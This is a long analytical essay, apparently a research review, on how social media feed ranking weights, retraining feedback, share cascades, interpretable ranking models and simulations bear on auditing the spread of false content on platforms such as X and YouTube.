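Bayiz and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that varying *α* produces every Pareto-optimal ranking. For example, suppose a reader looks only at the top post in the feed, and the three candidates have engagement and credibility scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). Putting the middle post first is Pareto optimal, because each of the others scores lower on either engagement or credibility. But no value of *α* puts it first, since one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum. A platform that ranks by a weighted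 sum therefore can't produce some of the possible compromises between engagement and credibility.

X's cut to its reply weight shows what a move along the frontier does to individual posts. Keep the weight on a like at 0.5 and on a repost at 1, and change only the reply weight, from 13.5 to 5. The predictions for these two posts are invented:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.04 |
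| Chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a repost | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Score with a reply weight of 13.5** | **0.255** | **0.300** |
| **Score with a reply weight of 5** | **0.170** | **0.130** |

Changing the weight on replies can reverse the order of two posts even when every prediction stays the same. Post A leads by 0.09 on likes and reposts, but post B's chance of a reply is 0.01 higher, so B ranks first when the weight on replies is above 9. Better predictions would not settle which post should rank first, because each leads on a different kind of engagement.

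An auditor with the predictions can check this sum but cannot call either weight a mistake. If borrowers default much more often than their scores predict, a bank can use its records to prove that the scorecard is wrong. No records could prove a reply weight of 13.5 wrong in that sense. Cutting that weight helps if post B is the false one but does harm if post A is.

Lenders also make policy choices, such as the cut-off of 560 that Nadia's lender chose to balance lost business against bad loans. But moving the cut-off only changes how many applicants the lender approves. It never puts Nadia ahead of an applicant who outscored her, whereas a platform that changes its weights reorders the list. Making the prediction layer more readable would not remove this difference in kind.

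A platform can at least give a reason for its weights. Employees usually choose them from experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, who add that simple weights are popular partly because designers can interpret them. They propose a rule instead. It rates each reaction on value-faithfulness, which is how much more often a user reacts that way to a post they value than to one they value less. It also considers how noisy the platform's prediction of that reaction is. In their model, the best weights for users are proportional to

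*value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction*

Suppose replies have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The rule then gives replies a weight of 5 and likes a weight of 10. Likes get twice the weight because the platform can predict them more reliably, even though they are half as faithful.

The researchers tested the rule on links shared on Facebook in 2017. They assumed that a "love" reaction means a user valued the link, measured how closely the other reactions were associated with it, and used each month's weights to rank the next month's links. Their weights put less misinformation at the top than Facebook's had, as judged by Facebook's fact-checking partners, although the rule has no term for truth. No users saw these rankings, so how they would have reacted is unknown. Treating "love" as a sign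 of value is still a policy choice, but an outsider can dispute that assumption more easily than a list of weights.

### When software sets the weights

On YouTube, people no longer choose every weight directly. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how Google sets a minimum, called a guardrail, for each secondary goal. Software then looks for the smallest weights that satisfy all of them:

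*minimise w₁² + … + wₙ², subject to Gᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every goal i*

Here *Gᵢ(w)* is the level of goal *i* under the weights *w*, and *εᵢ* is its guardrail. YouTube estimates those levels by showing two random candidates in prominent places for a small fraction of requests. The software checks which of the two a given set of weights would have ranked higher and how the user responded to that video. Google repeats the whole process on a regular schedule, such as daily.

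Google has a good reason to let software adjust the weights. In one experiment, engineers made a model change that they knew would reduce a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight, but by only 2.25% when the software reset the weight. Routine retraining alone typically moves that metric by 0.8%, so a feed can change even if the platform never changes its weights.

The weights can change from one day to the next even when the company's policy hasn't, so an auditor would find the guardrails more useful. Guardrails set limits on the losses the platform will accept. The feed either meets them or doesn't, so an auditor could call a breach a failure, which isn't possible with a weight. Chang and colleagues do not discuss false content, but a platform could set a similar limit on exposure to low-credibility sources. Their software's estimates seem accurate enough for this.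 Across 100 past experiments, the estimated change in one metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the change YouTube measured live.

### Training on the model's own effects

Changing weights are harder to audit because the predictions they apply to also change. One reason is that a feed changes the behaviour it learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their first example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction. Similarly, a platform may predict that people will watch a video, put it at the top of their feeds and record that they watched it.

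Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D(θ)* for the data that people generate once the model is in use. Retraining then means

*θₜ₊₁ = the settings that best fit D(θₜ)*

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it caused produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model quickly if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than a half and 0 if it predicts a half or more, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers extensions to users who influence each other and to several models at once, all with similar limits on how strongly people respond. Under strong feedback,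 a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the best reply to this worry. He supposes that the time people spend on a video has one part that the model does not affect, such as the video's quality, and another that the model causes by promoting it:

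*average watch time = s + β × predicted watch time*

Say *s* is 10 minutes, *β* is 0.5 and the first model predicts zero. Successive retrainings predict 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes and approach 20. At 20 the prediction is exactly right, and half of the watching is the feed's own doing. If *β* is 1.2, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions, *δ*, can stop this. If *β* is positive and *δ* is large enough, the predictions settle at

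*s ÷ (1 + δ − β)*

If *β* is the same for every video, each prediction is the same multiple of that video's quality. The ranker then orders the videos by quality, however strong the feedback is.

The result is weaker if some posts gain more from promotion than others, which Hardt's formula also allows for. For example, a careful report might have an *s* of 10 and a *β* of 0.2, and a sensational one an *s* of 8 and a *β* of 0.6. With no penalty, their predictions settle at 12.5 and 20, so the sensational report ranks first. A penalty of 2 puts the careful report first, at about 3.6 to 3.3, but those predictions are far below the time people actually spend. In any case, the stable part is whatever attracts people to a post regardless of its place in the feed. It need not have anything to do with accuracy, and a false rumour may have plenty of it.

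Lending has the same feedback loop, but it runs far more slowly. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a loan went bad. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that learns from clicks and likes as they arrive. The system copies newly trained embeddings to the live service about every minute and updates the rest of the network once a day. The models take up several terabytes, and ByteDance saves a full snapshot only once a day, so the exact version that ranked a post at noon may no longer exist by evening.

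Slower updates might reduce accuracy only slightly. On a public advertising dataset, Liu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.7966 with updates every five hours, 0.7978 with hourly updates and 0.7980 with half-hourly ones. On that test, a platform that updated hourly and archived each version would have lost only 0.0002 in AUC compared with half-hourly updates. Returning to ordinary training in large batches would reduce accuracy much more, since continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% in a live test on an advertising model.

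Archived versions would also let an auditor measure the feedback. When predictions go from 10 to 15 to 17.5, the second change is half the first, so *β* is 0.5. Hardt proves that three successive versions are enough in his basic model. This works only if quality and feedback both stay constant across those versions, which they probably wouldn't in a feed full of breaking news.

### Errors that multiply

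If a lender wrongly approves a few more loans than before, it loses roughly what those loans cost. Shares of a false post don't add up like this, because each one can lead to others. Suppose that every share produces *r* further shares on average. Counting the first share, the average cascade has

*1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

shares, as long as *r* is below 1.

| Further shares per share | Average shares in the cascade |
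|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If each share leads to an average of 0.95 new shares instead of 0.90, an increase of less than 6%, the post's total reach doubles. This could happen if 90 people saw each share, 1% of them passed it on, and a new ranking rule then showed each share to five more people.

Such a change is easy to miss in a sample of individual decisions. Suppose the ranker still shows each share to 90 people but picks people slightly more likely to share, so 1.056% of them pass it on instead of 1%. An auditor would need about half a million views from each version of the ranker to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test.

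The formula assumes that every share leads to the same number of further shares and that the post never runs out of new readers. Real cascades slow down as fewer new readers remain. Most stop almost immediately and a few grow huge, so 10 and 20 are averages that hardly any post would match.

There is some evidence that acting early matters. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note attached within 12 hours prevents 673 reposts on average, compared with 285 for a note attached after 12 to 23 hours and about 2 for one attached after 47 hours. Posts that get a quick note may be more popular to begin with, so speed may not account for the whole gap.

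A platform that lowered the average from 0.95 to 0.90 would halve the reach of false posts, so an auditor should check a formula early for any term that rewards reshares.

Credit decisions also have collective effects, such as a lender refusing one group far more often than another, but an examiner can find that pattern by counting decisions. A feed differs in kind from a scorecard because an auditor would also have to follow a post from share to share to learn how far it had travelled. Even a complete and accurate explanation of why each user saw the post would not account for most of its reach.

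### Posters who write for the formula

Borrowers game credit scores too. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change what they can, such as how many credit lines they have open, to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Each applicant changes an input more if the model gives it more weight and if it is easier to change. Lenders have some protection because they don't have to publish their points, whereas X has published its weights.

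*Choosing the Right Weights* models how publishers would respond to the weights. Two publishers compete for the top place in one reader's feed. Each can put effort into attracting a reaction, for instance with a clickbait headline, but extra effort quickly becomes harder to make. At equilibrium both make the same effort, so the reader is as likely to see the better item first as if neither had made any. The effort is wasted, but the best weights for the reader don't change.

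This result is reassuring for anyone who wants platforms to publish their weights, but it assumes that both publishers face the same costs. Someone who invents stories can probably write an enraging post more cheaply than a newspaper that has to check its facts, in which case their efforts would no longer cancel out. The model also assumes that effort doesn't change the item's value, but Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that Facebook's 2018 weights were helping divisive content go viral and so encouraging people to make more of it.

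X's weights apply to predictions instead of counts, so a group of users cannot directly lower a post's score by all reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that their reports could still affect moderation or the data that X trains on, and through that data, later predictions.

People can game both loan scores and feed rankings, but gaming is probably a bigger problem for feeds because people can see within hours how a post has done and try again the same day. Few people apply for loans often enough to learn what works.

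### What a log could hold still

Banks deal with drift and gaming by monitoring their scorecards and recording which version they used. A platform could do the same for its weighting layer, which is far smaller than the models beneath it. In the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights had a default of 0.0. X set the real values at runtime, and they could differ between experimental groups. X has since published its main weights, but a single publication does not show which values applied to a given user on a given day.

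Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of the system into four classes. An outsider can fully inspect the parts in the first class. In the second, the outsider can see the logic but not the live values; in the third, only the call to an outside service; and in the fourth, only a name. Publishing the live values would move the weights from the second class to the first. The model that predicts engagement is in the third class and would stay there however fully the weights were recorded.

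They also want X to give its releases version numbers that match the live system and to mark code that no longer runs. The 2025 release still contained old code that referred to 36 parameters X no longer defined anywhere, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. An auditor who did not check whether that code was in use could have reported on rules that X had already dropped.

A useful log would store each post's predictions, the time, the weights and experimental settings in force, and the version of the model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 35 posts in a feed with about sixty predictions each, or about 2,100 numbers, so a platform could easily store a large random sample of feeds. An auditor could use the log to recompute the scores, find the weight at which a false post would have lost its place, and check whether the feed met its guardrails. The platform would have to keep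 the log long enough for the verdicts to arrive, since a post it ranks at noon may not have a note until three the next morning.

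## Tests of interpretable models on ranking and recommendation

An auditor with a complete log of a feed's predictions still could not see why the models made them. A platform could fix this by building its prediction layer from interpretable models, if those rank nearly as well as opaque ones. Researchers have tested interpretable models offline by having each one sort stored search results, films or products, then comparing its order with records of what people judged relevant or chose.

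### Why facts about the user cancel

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, adapted GAMs, which add up one curve per input, to ranking. The team, at Google, met a problem that lenders don't have. A ranker knows some facts about each item, such as a hotel's price, and other facts that are the same for every item in the list, such as the user's region. Call the item facts *x* and the shared facts *q*. The obvious additive model gives item *i* the score

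*sᵢ = f₁(xᵢ₁) + … + fₙ(xᵢₙ) + h₁(q₁) + … + hₘ(qₘ)*

The order of items *i* and *k* depends only on the difference between their scores. Every *h* term appears in both scores, so it drops out:

*sᵢ − sₖ = [f₁(xᵢ₁) − f₁(xₖ₁)] + … + [fₙ(xᵢₙ) − fₙ(xₖₙ)]*

If the user's region added three points to every hotel's score, the hotels would stay in the same order. Most methods of training a ranker also use only the differences between scores, so they can't learn the *h* curves. If a platform used Nadia's scorecard to order posts for her, none of the scorecard's four inputs would affect the order, because all four describe Nadia, not the posts.

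Zhuang and colleagues let the shared facts set the weights on the item curves instead:

*sᵢ = w₁(q) f₁(xᵢ₁) + … + wₙ(q) fₙ(xᵢₙ)*

Suppose hotel A scores 0.8 for distance and 0.3 for price, and hotel B scores 0.2 and 0.7. If the weights for someone searching on a phone are 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for price, A wins by 0.65 to 0.35. If the weights are reversed for someone on a desktop computer, B wins by 0.55 to 0.45. The curves are the same for both, so an auditor can read them once and then look up the weights for each kind of user. Each weight is a sum of contributions from the shared facts, and the model's design prevents negative weights, which would turn a curve upside down.

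In a feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum of several predictions, a fact about the user alone can change the order. Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. For one user, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so B leads by 0.12 to 0.10. For another user who is twice as likely to like any post but otherwise the same, A leads by 0.15 to 0.14. Her habit makes likes count for more relative to replies, just as *w(q)* would. An auditor can ignore such habits only if the feed ranks by a single prediction.

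### How well the curves ranked

The usual measure of a ranking is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In the search datasets, each result has a grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 4. NDCG at 5 adds up the following quantity for the top five results:

*(2^grade − 1) ÷ log₂(position + 1)*

NDCG then divides the total by the total for the best possible order. Suppose a search finds three pages with grades of 3, 2 and 0. The best order gives 7 + 1.89 = 8.89. Swapping the first two pages gives 3 + 4.42 = 7.42, for an NDCG of 0.83, or 83 on the scale most papers use.

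| NDCG at 5 | Web search (WEB30K) | Web search (Yahoo) | Chrome Web Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM trained to predict each item's grade | 33.55 | 69.62 | 34.01 |
| GAM trained to put items in order | 43.29 | 71.32 | 34.94 |
| The same, with weights set by context | No context data | No context data | 39.88 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 45.38 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models in the first two rows have the same structure, but one was trained to predict grades and the other to order results. Much of the training to predict grades goes into telling poor results apart, which hardly matters at the top of the list. Zhuang and colleagues also shuffled each input in turn and measured how much the ranking suffered. In the model trained for order, the inputs with the tallest curves tended to matter most. Curve height did not reliably indicate importance in the model trained on grades, so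 an auditor relying on it could have investigated the wrong input.

In the store data, the labels were clicks and installations, and the context was the user's region, language and route to the page. The team could plot the weights for each region side by side and see that those for the United States and Britain were similar.

The comparison with an unrestricted network covers only WEB30K, where the interpretable model scored about two points lower. All three datasets also differ from news feed data. The store data had 15 inputs about each item, WEB30K had 136 and Yahoo's had up to 700. Yahoo did not disclose what its inputs mean, so an auditor could plot a curve for every one without knowing what any of them represents. X's transformer ranker has few named inputs to plot.

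A feed has to score many posts at once, so speed matters too. Zhuang and colleagues replaced each curve with a few straight lines, which made the model 17 to 23 times faster on the search data but lowered NDCG at 5 on WEB30K from 43.29 to 41.90. The lines fitted worst where examples were scarce, and the team suspected that some of those rare items deserved high scores. Viral posts are also rare and extreme, so an auditor should first check the parts of the simplified curves that score them.

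### Adding pairs of inputs

*ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding pairs of inputs to the model. The method adapts LambdaMART, a strong opaque ranker made of many decision trees, by first restricting each tree to one input. It then selects up to 50 useful pairs and adds trees that are each limited to one pair. An auditor can read the resulting model as curves and heat maps, like those of an explainable boosting machine.

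On WEB30K, the older ranking GAM scored 45.73 for NDCG at 10, the single-input version of ILMART scored 47.05, and the version with 46 pairs of inputs scored 49.55. Unrestricted LambdaMART scored nearly 52. The pairs and the better training closed roughly 60% of the gap between the older GAM and LambdaMART, but Lucchese and colleagues call the remaining difference "marked". Given this result, the earlier two-point drop looks like an underestimate, since the neural network that Zhuang and colleagues used was probably not the strongest opaque ranker available.

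ILMART also dropped unneeded inputs, keeping 79 of 136 on WEB30K and 153 of 699 on Yahoo. An auditor would still have about 200 plots to read for Yahoo.

### When the model learns hidden tastes

Two people of the same age and occupation may like different films. Recommenders usually handle this by learning an embedding for each user and each item from past choices. Guo, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation Systems by Generalized Additive Models with Manifest and Latent Interactions*, added such embeddings to a GAM to see how much would stay readable. Their model has the form

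*g(E[y]) = constant + user curves + item curves + heat maps + (u₁v₁ + … + uᵣvᵣ)*

Each heat map pairs one fact about the user with one about the item. The last part multiplies the user's embedding *u* by the item's embedding *v*, and training fits it only to what the readable parts did not predict.

In one test, the model predicted which of 54 American universities would admit each of about 14,000 students. The university's rank accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the model's predictions, the student's grades for 9.2%, and the embeddings for 41.5%. Grades and the student's chosen subject, which together accounted for 12.6%, add the same amount to every university's score for a given student, so they do not affect the order. The embeddings accounted for nearly half of the remaining variation, which could affect the order.

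Guo and colleagues made the embeddings easier to interpret by pulling those of similar users together, and likewise for items. This let them draw a heat map of 11 groups of students against 3 groups of universities. An auditor can see from the map that one group of students suits one group of universities unusually well, but has to guess why from the groups' average profiles.

The groups are most useful for new items, which have no history. The model gives a new item the average embedding of the group it resembles. Every false rumour starts as a new post, so a feed built this way would first rank it using recorded facts about the post and the user's past choices. An auditor could at least see which group the model had put the post in. The grouping also helped accuracy. For users or universities new to the model, its AUC was 0.730, compared with 0.665 for DeepFM, a neural recommender.

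With familiar users and items, the results were mixed. The model was slightly better than its rivals at predicting purchases of bank products. But on a million film ratings, its average error was 0.71 stars, compared with 0.67 for DeepFM. On the university data, its AUC was 0.749, compared with 0.778 for boosted trees.

### Copying an opaque ranker

If a platform keeps its opaque ranker, an auditor can train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures how far the copy departs from the original by

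*average of (surrogate's prediction − original's prediction)²*

The auditor needs only the original model's predictions, so this works without access to its code. But the result depends on which cases go into the average, and a close match is not evidence that either model predicts real outcomes well.

Surrogate models can come quite close to the models they copy. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted flaws in clinical models and had a language model examine them by sending in cases and reading the predictions. A typical examination took 16 minutes. The language model's surrogates differed from the originals by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, or about 13% in the odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. The language model's average difference was largest for neural networks, at 0.269. A feed's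 prediction layer is a neural network with far more inputs than a clinical model, so copying it would probably be harder.

A small average difference between the surrogate and the ranker can also hide how the ranker treats false posts. Suppose 2% of posts are false, and the ranker raises the log-odds of a reshare by 0.5 for each of them. A surrogate that ignored this boost but copied everything else perfectly would have an average error of only 0.01. An auditor would have to measure the error on false posts separately, which requires labelled posts.

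A surrogate may correctly predict another model's output without working the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that when one language model matched another's predictions, the two did not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that copied a neural network closely but missed whatever made it more accurate than simpler models. Some predicted real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

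In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a neural recommender trained on film ratings by deleting from a user's history the films each explanation named. If an explanation correctly names the four films that led to a recommendation, deleting them should push the recommended film down the list. With explanations from a version of LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around one user's history, the recommended film stayed in the top five 93.8% of the time after the deletions, compared with 68.7% for their own method, SPINRec.

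SPINRec had some advantage, because it generates several explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. Some of its failures may not be errors, because a list of four films can't explain a recommendation that rests on small contributions from fifty. A feed that learns from hundreds of past actions probably has the same problem, but a scorecard with four inputs never does.

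Researchers in this field have rarely studied whether explanations are faithful, and have more often studied whether users find them persuasive or satisfying. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) trains its explanations to make recommendations more accurate, and notes that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

### Looking inside the embeddings

Explanations of single recommendations typically leave the embeddings themselves opaque, as *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out. Each number in an embedding may mix several meanings, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders that favour already popular items, describes it in two steps. The first turns an embedding *x* into a much longer list *a*, in which only the *K* largest values survive and all others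 become zero. The second tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

*x̂ = Wa + b*

Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Only a few entries can be active at a time, so each tends to specialise, and a researcher can name an entry by looking at what activates it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) tested this on recommenders that, like X's, learn from a sequence of past actions. It reports entries with recognisable meanings, and changing an entry shifted the recommendations as its meaning suggested. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses the method to make recommenders steerable. If an entry were active for false posts, an auditor could turn it down and see which posts leave the feed. Checking such an entry would be harder than checking one for popularity, which anyone with the log can measure by counting how often people chose an item. Truth can't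 be counted this way, so the auditor would have to compare the entry's activity with fact-checkers' verdicts.

A researcher may also name an entry after something the ranker never learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *THE DEAD SALMONS OF AI INTERPRETABILITY*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. An auditor could guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the ranker. If an apparent "false news" entry appears there too, finding one in the trained ranker is not evidence of anything it learned.

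Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to doing research that was likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

### Forcing predictions through readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of human-chosen concepts, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. For a feed, the concepts might include "angry", "about an election" and "cites a source". According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), researchers have mostly used these models to classify images. Early versions needed people to label every example with its concepts, but models that link text to images have since made that unnecessary.

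Letting software choose the concepts is risky. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that there is no statistical reason for the concepts that predict best to mean anything to a person, and suggests offering an expert several sets of concepts to choose from.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to recommenders, with a written profile of each user as the bottleneck. One model describes every song, film trailer or item of clothing in words, without its title. Another condenses the descriptions of a user's past choices into a short profile, which the user can read and edit. An encoder then turns the profile into 1,024 numbers, which a conventional recommender uses to score the items. An auditor could read a user's profile, but not see how the system turns it into a score.

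To check that the recommender used the profile, the team removed every reference to one film genre, or added a single mention of a new one, and counted the films of that genre in the top 20. Removing a genre sharply reduced its share. Adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others, such as drama, which describes about half the films. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" had a consistent effect only when the team had also trained the model on profiles containing dislikes.

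In tests by Öncel and colleagues, relying on the profile alone lowered NDCG at 100 by 3% to 6% for films, depending on the underlying recommender, and by 9% to 32% for music. These results are less reassuring than their conclusion that the method does not significantly worsen recommendations. Creating or updating a profile took 10 to 13 seconds, which is fine for a profile that changes once a week but awkward for a feed that updates after every tap.

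### The missing test on false content

None of these experiments measured false content. Their datasets contained relevance grades for search results or records of what people clicked, bought, rated or played, and a false page can be highly relevant to a search. The concepts that Öncel and colleagues edited were genres, colours and types of clothing. The experiments show that interpretable rankers can work, sometimes with noticeably lower accuracy, but they don't show whether interpretability would help anyone detect a feed that favours false content.

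There is a good mathematical reason to think it might. In a ranking GAM, a post's score is a sum, so the average score of any group of posts is the sum of its average contributions. For posts competing in the same feeds,

*average score of false posts − average score of true posts = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ*

where *Dⱼ* is the gap in the average contribution of input *j*. Suppose false posts score 0.30 higher, with 0.22 of that from emotive wording, 0.11 from early replies and −0.03 from the age of the author's account. The auditor knows at once where to look, and can flatten the curve for emotive wording, re-sort the same posts and count how many false ones leave the top ten. Overlapping inputs would blur these figures, as they do in any additive model. The sum is also no longer exact if the feed uses a separate GAM for each reaction and converts the results to probabilities before weighting them.

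To test this properly, researchers would need a log of real feeds that includes the posts each user could have seen but didn't. Fact-checkers would label a random sample of posts from the log, since a sample of viral posts would reflect the old ranker's choices. The researchers would train an opaque ranker and an interpretable one on the same inputs and reactions. They would then compare the share of false posts in each ranker's top ten with the share in a chronological feed.

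That would show which ranker amplifies false posts more. To test whether people can tell, the researchers could plant flaws, as the clinical study did. They would make several copies of each ranker and tamper with half of them, ideally by boosting a feature common in false posts, such as emotive wording, which a real ranker would be more likely to learn than a rule about truth. Auditors would have to pick out the altered copies, without being told which they were, and name the cause. Some auditors would get the curves, others a surrogate and others only the ranked posts, and all would get the same fact-checks. If the auditors with the curves did no better than the rest, readability would have added little.

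The test would need many labelled posts. If false posts filled 2% of the top places in a clean copy and 2.4% in a tampered one, an auditor with only the ranked posts would need about 21,000 places from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. Popular posts appear in many feeds, so the auditor would have fewer posts to check, but the repetition would make the comparison less precise. Because the posts are stored, the experiment would count the first people to see a false post but not those who saw it because someone reshared it.

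## Models and simulations of how ranking rules spread false content

Researchers can't tell from stored posts how people would react to a feed in a different order. Without access to a live platform, they can build a model of the feed and its users, change the ranking rule and watch what spreads. They have to decide how the simulated users behave, so a result may come from the ranking rule or from those decisions.

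In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Pan Li and Shuang Gao tested whether adding up predictions gives an advantage to posts that link to low-credibility sources. They trained a copy of X's 2023 ranker on about a million posts from a collection of 40.3 million about the 2024 American election, then changed only the weighting layer.

### Trading likes for replies

With X's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a 27% chance of a like was worth as much as a 1% chance of a reply. This 27 to 1 ratio was the same for every post, even one predicted to get no replies. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones because the user has to write something. They worry that a post can climb the feed on fast reactions alone.

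Any rule that trades fast reactions for slow ones at fixed rates can be proved to put posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Only one set of weights gives that order, apart from multiplying them all by the same number. In the proof, fixed exchange rates mean that the combinations of predictions with equal scores form flat, parallel surfaces, and only a weighted sum, or a rule that orders posts the same way, has surfaces like that. Anyone who wants an order that no set of weights can produce has to change the formula's form.

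Li and Gao tried three other forms. The one they recommend is a gate:

*gated score = weighted sum × σ((S − θ) ÷ 0.5)*

Here *S* is the part of the weighted sum that comes from replies and quotes, and *θ* is a threshold. The function *σ*, which always gives a number between 0 and 1, lets a post exactly at the threshold keep half its score. Two invented posts show the effect of a threshold of 1:

| | Post A | Post B |
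|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of a repost | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of a like | 40% | 20% |
| **Weighted sum** | **1.24** | **1.24** |
| Part from replies | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Share of the score it keeps | 28% | 54% |
| **Gated score** | **0.35** | **0.67** |

The weighted sum gives the posts equal scores, but the gate puts post B well ahead. An auditor could read this rule almost as easily as the original, since it adds only a threshold and a number that sets how sharply the gate closes.

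### A simplified copy of X

The simulated ranker is the same type of neural network that X used in 2023, but it has 18 inputs instead of several thousand. Ten inputs describe the author's account, such as the number of followers, and eight describe the post and when it appeared. The network predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes. X's 2023 weights did not include quotes, so Li and Gao gave quotes a weight of 2.

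Each test post then goes through four steps:

1. The ranker makes its predictions, and the scoring rule turns them into a score.
2. The simulator gives a post with the median score about 101 views, a post with twice that score about 202, and so on.
3. A random draw decides whether the post gets any reactions. About 22% of posts do.
4. For those posts, the simulator multiplies the views by each predicted chance to get an expected number of reactions. It then draws the actual numbers from a distribution in which a few posts get far more than the rest.

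Li and Gao chose the constants in these steps to match real reply counts, so the close averages of 8.9 replies per simulated post and 8.2 per real post are not surprising. Views are a better test because Li and Gao had not fitted the simulator to them. Among 18,884 labelled original posts, those linking to low-credibility sources received 20.6% of real impressions and 22.1% of simulated views. The simulator did worse on viral posts. The most-viewed tenth of posts received 98.1% of real impressions, but the top tenth in the simulation received only 82.5% of views.

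The simulated feed leaves out much of what makes a real feed hard to audit. Each post has one score for all users, whereas X calculates a separate score for each user. Reposts count as reactions but don't show the post to anyone else, so the model omits the compounding growth of real cascades. One of the paper's robustness checks varies the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000 and gets identical results. The check was almost certain to pass because each post's outcome depends only on its own score and predictions.

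Li and Gao also kept the ranker fixed instead of retraining it on the reactions it produced. They say their figures therefore describe an immediate change, not the feed's long-term state. They add that a production ranker trained on far more data could behave differently.

### The posts that were already behind

A post has a credibility label in this study only if it links to a site on a list of unreliable sites or a list of mainstream news outlets, which 2.2% of the posts do. On average, low-credibility posts received about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones.

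Li and Gao define the credibility gap as the average for low-credibility posts minus the average for high-credibility posts. This difference is already negative, so when they write that a rule narrows the gap, low-credibility posts fall further behind, and when they write that a rule widens it, those posts catch up.

Despite the paper's title, these data do not show misinformation outperforming reliable news. Li and Gao acknowledge that low-credibility posts do not necessarily get more engagement overall. The advantage they describe is relative to a feed that promotes posts only after they get replies or quotes. This baseline is legitimate, but it can't show whether X's feed spread these posts further than a chronological feed would have.

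The study does find that low-credibility posts draw more reposts and fewer replies than high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. The ranker's predictions for these posts follow the same pattern, and multiplying the averages by the 2023 weights shows how much each action contributed to the score:

| Action and weight | Low-credibility: chance | Points | High-credibility: chance | Points |
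|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply (13.5) | 23.8% | 3.21 | 28.2% | 3.81 |
| Repost (1) | 32.3% | 0.32 | 30.3% | 0.30 |
| Like (0.5) | 48.5% | 0.24 | 46.6% | 0.23 |
| Quote (2) | 10.3% | 0.21 | 11.6% | 0.23 |

Low-credibility posts gained about 0.03 points from their extra likes and reposts and lost about 0.6 from having fewer replies. These fast reactions made up only about a seventh of the posts' score. In principle they could substitute for replies, but the 2023 formula gave them so little weight that the average post could not gain much from them. They would matter more for a post with almost no predicted replies.

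### Thousands of other weights

Li and Gao compared scoring rules on 5,000 posts, half of them low-credibility. Halving the weight on replies helped the low-credibility posts slightly. They then tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them widened the gap between the two groups. Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero narrowed the gap, but only 6.9% as much as the gate did.

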